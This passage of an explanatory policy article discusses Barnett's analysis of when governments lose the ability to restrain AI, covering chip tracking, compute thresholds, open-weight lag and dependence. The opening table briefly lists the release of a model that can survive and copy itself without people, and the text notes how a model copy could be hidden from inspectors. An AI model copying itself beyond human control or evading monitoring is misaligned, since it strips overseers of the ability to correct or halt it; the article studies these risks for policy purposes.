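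|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer computation when a model answers | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and copy itself without people | None | None |
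| Politics | None | Dependence and public support; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Five of the pathways are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. The hardest to reverse mostly involve knowledge or files. A government can reopen talks with a rival or resist a lobby, but it can't remove researchers' knowledge of a more efficient training method.

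Developing a dangerous model is central to the scheme because eight of the other pathways could lead directly to it. Training leaves many copies of a model across thousands of chips, and its developer could hide one more easily than a thief could steal one. Even a government that had deleted every copy would struggle to prove it to a rival. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor the far larger number of computers that run models, as well as those that train them.

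Only one of the 15 pathways, societal dependence, results directly from widespread use of AI. Barnett argues that as firms, armies and households come to rely on AI, the most visible downsides of restraint grow, even if the danger grows faster. Adoption also contributes indirectly to some of the other pathways, since customers fund research, chips and lobbying. But a country where hardly anyone used a chatbot could still lose the option if someone elsewhere released a dangerous model. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the pathways are not equally likely, so the number of pathways in each group doesn't measure how much that group matters.

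The window Barnett describes also applies to fewer policies than the title suggests. The monitoring scheme is for governments that want strong assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model, and Barnett accepts that it is less useful for rules based on legal liability or companies' reports. A government that could no longer halt development could still fine a company for a dangerous product.

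### What acting early would cost

Barnett thinks nobody can see a point of no return coming. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to act before the signals are clearer. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and building trust between the United States and China.

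Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that a government will later want to restrain AI, and a 30% chance that it will be unable to by then unless it takes some early step. In 3% of cases, the step would let the government restrain AI when it otherwise couldn't. If that power were worth $1 trillion in those cases, the step would be worth taking at any cost below $30 billion. A register of large chip clusters would cost much less, but a long freeze on new models could easily cost more.

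People who take human extinction seriously would say $1 trillion is far too low, and with a much higher figure almost any precaution passes the test. Almost no precaution passes if the 10% is replaced with something close to zero, as people who think the danger is science fiction would do. Collingridge's problem remains because the decision depends on an early estimate of harm that a government would find hard to defend in public.

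Some of the recommendations also have less obvious drawbacks. Barnett suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few firms that are often their competitors. Export controls on chipmaking equipment could also backfire by giving the excluded countries a strong reason to build their own supply chain. If they succeeded, they would end the concentration that the controls were meant to protect.

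*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, agrees with Barnett that the matter is urgent but warns that the AI Act may have been premature and could lock institutions into the wrong path. The two positions are compatible if governments distinguish between keeping an option open and using it. Chip registers, incident reports and a tested shutdown procedure don't depend on a theory of what AI will do, as a cap on capabilities or a ban on releases does, and a government can easily drop them later. The June order shows the risk of acting on such a theory, because the government withdrew a product worldwide over a capability that customers of rival companies already had. Barnett's argument is strong for the steps that are easy to drop. For caps and bans, a government needs evidence of a specific danger, and ideally a law with an expiry date.

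### Signs that leverage is slipping

Points of no return may be invisible, but governments can still watch the conditions that their levers depend on.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 | Sign that leverage is slipping |
|---|---|---|
| Chip concentration | A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and large data centres hold most of the computing power | Enough untracked chips exist for a large training run |
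| Compute needed for a given capability | Falling 3-fold to 60-fold a year, on the estimates Barnett cites | Small clusters can train models that recently needed the largest ones |
| Lag of open-weight models | A matter of months | The lag is shorter than the time a government takes to respond |
| Dependence | Most workers could manage for a day without AI | Officials have to exempt hospitals or banks from a shutdown |

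For chips, the number that inspectors can't account for matters more than the share. If inspectors can account for 90% of the world's chips, and later for 95% of a stock ten times as large, the share they can account for has risen, but the number of missing chips has grown fivefold. Smuggling makes the count less reliable. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over claims that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he was unaware of any diversion.

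The falling need for compute mainly weakens rules with a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 1,000 chips could train it after about four years and two months. At 60-fold a year, that would take 13 to 14 months. During the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, the number of chips needed would fall about 5-fold on the low estimate and 465-fold on the high one. Because these estimates are so far apart, a regulator needs the power to change its threshold without going back to Congress.

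Restricting hosted models can keep a capability scarce roughly until open-weight models catch up. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that this took about three months on average. Keeping a hacking model away from the public might therefore give software makers a useful three months to fix flaws in their products. A rule that takes two years to enforce would come long after anyone could download a model with the same capability. The lag also varies a lot, and there was none for the exploit that led to the June order.

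Dependence is the hardest condition to judge from past shutdowns. Fable had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Like the TikTok Lite rewards, it was a new product on an established service. No government has tried suspending every model from one supplier, which would be a much harder test. But AI services sometimes have accidental outages, and after each one a regulator could ask hospitals, banks and software firms which work stopped, for how long, and whether they had another supplier ready.
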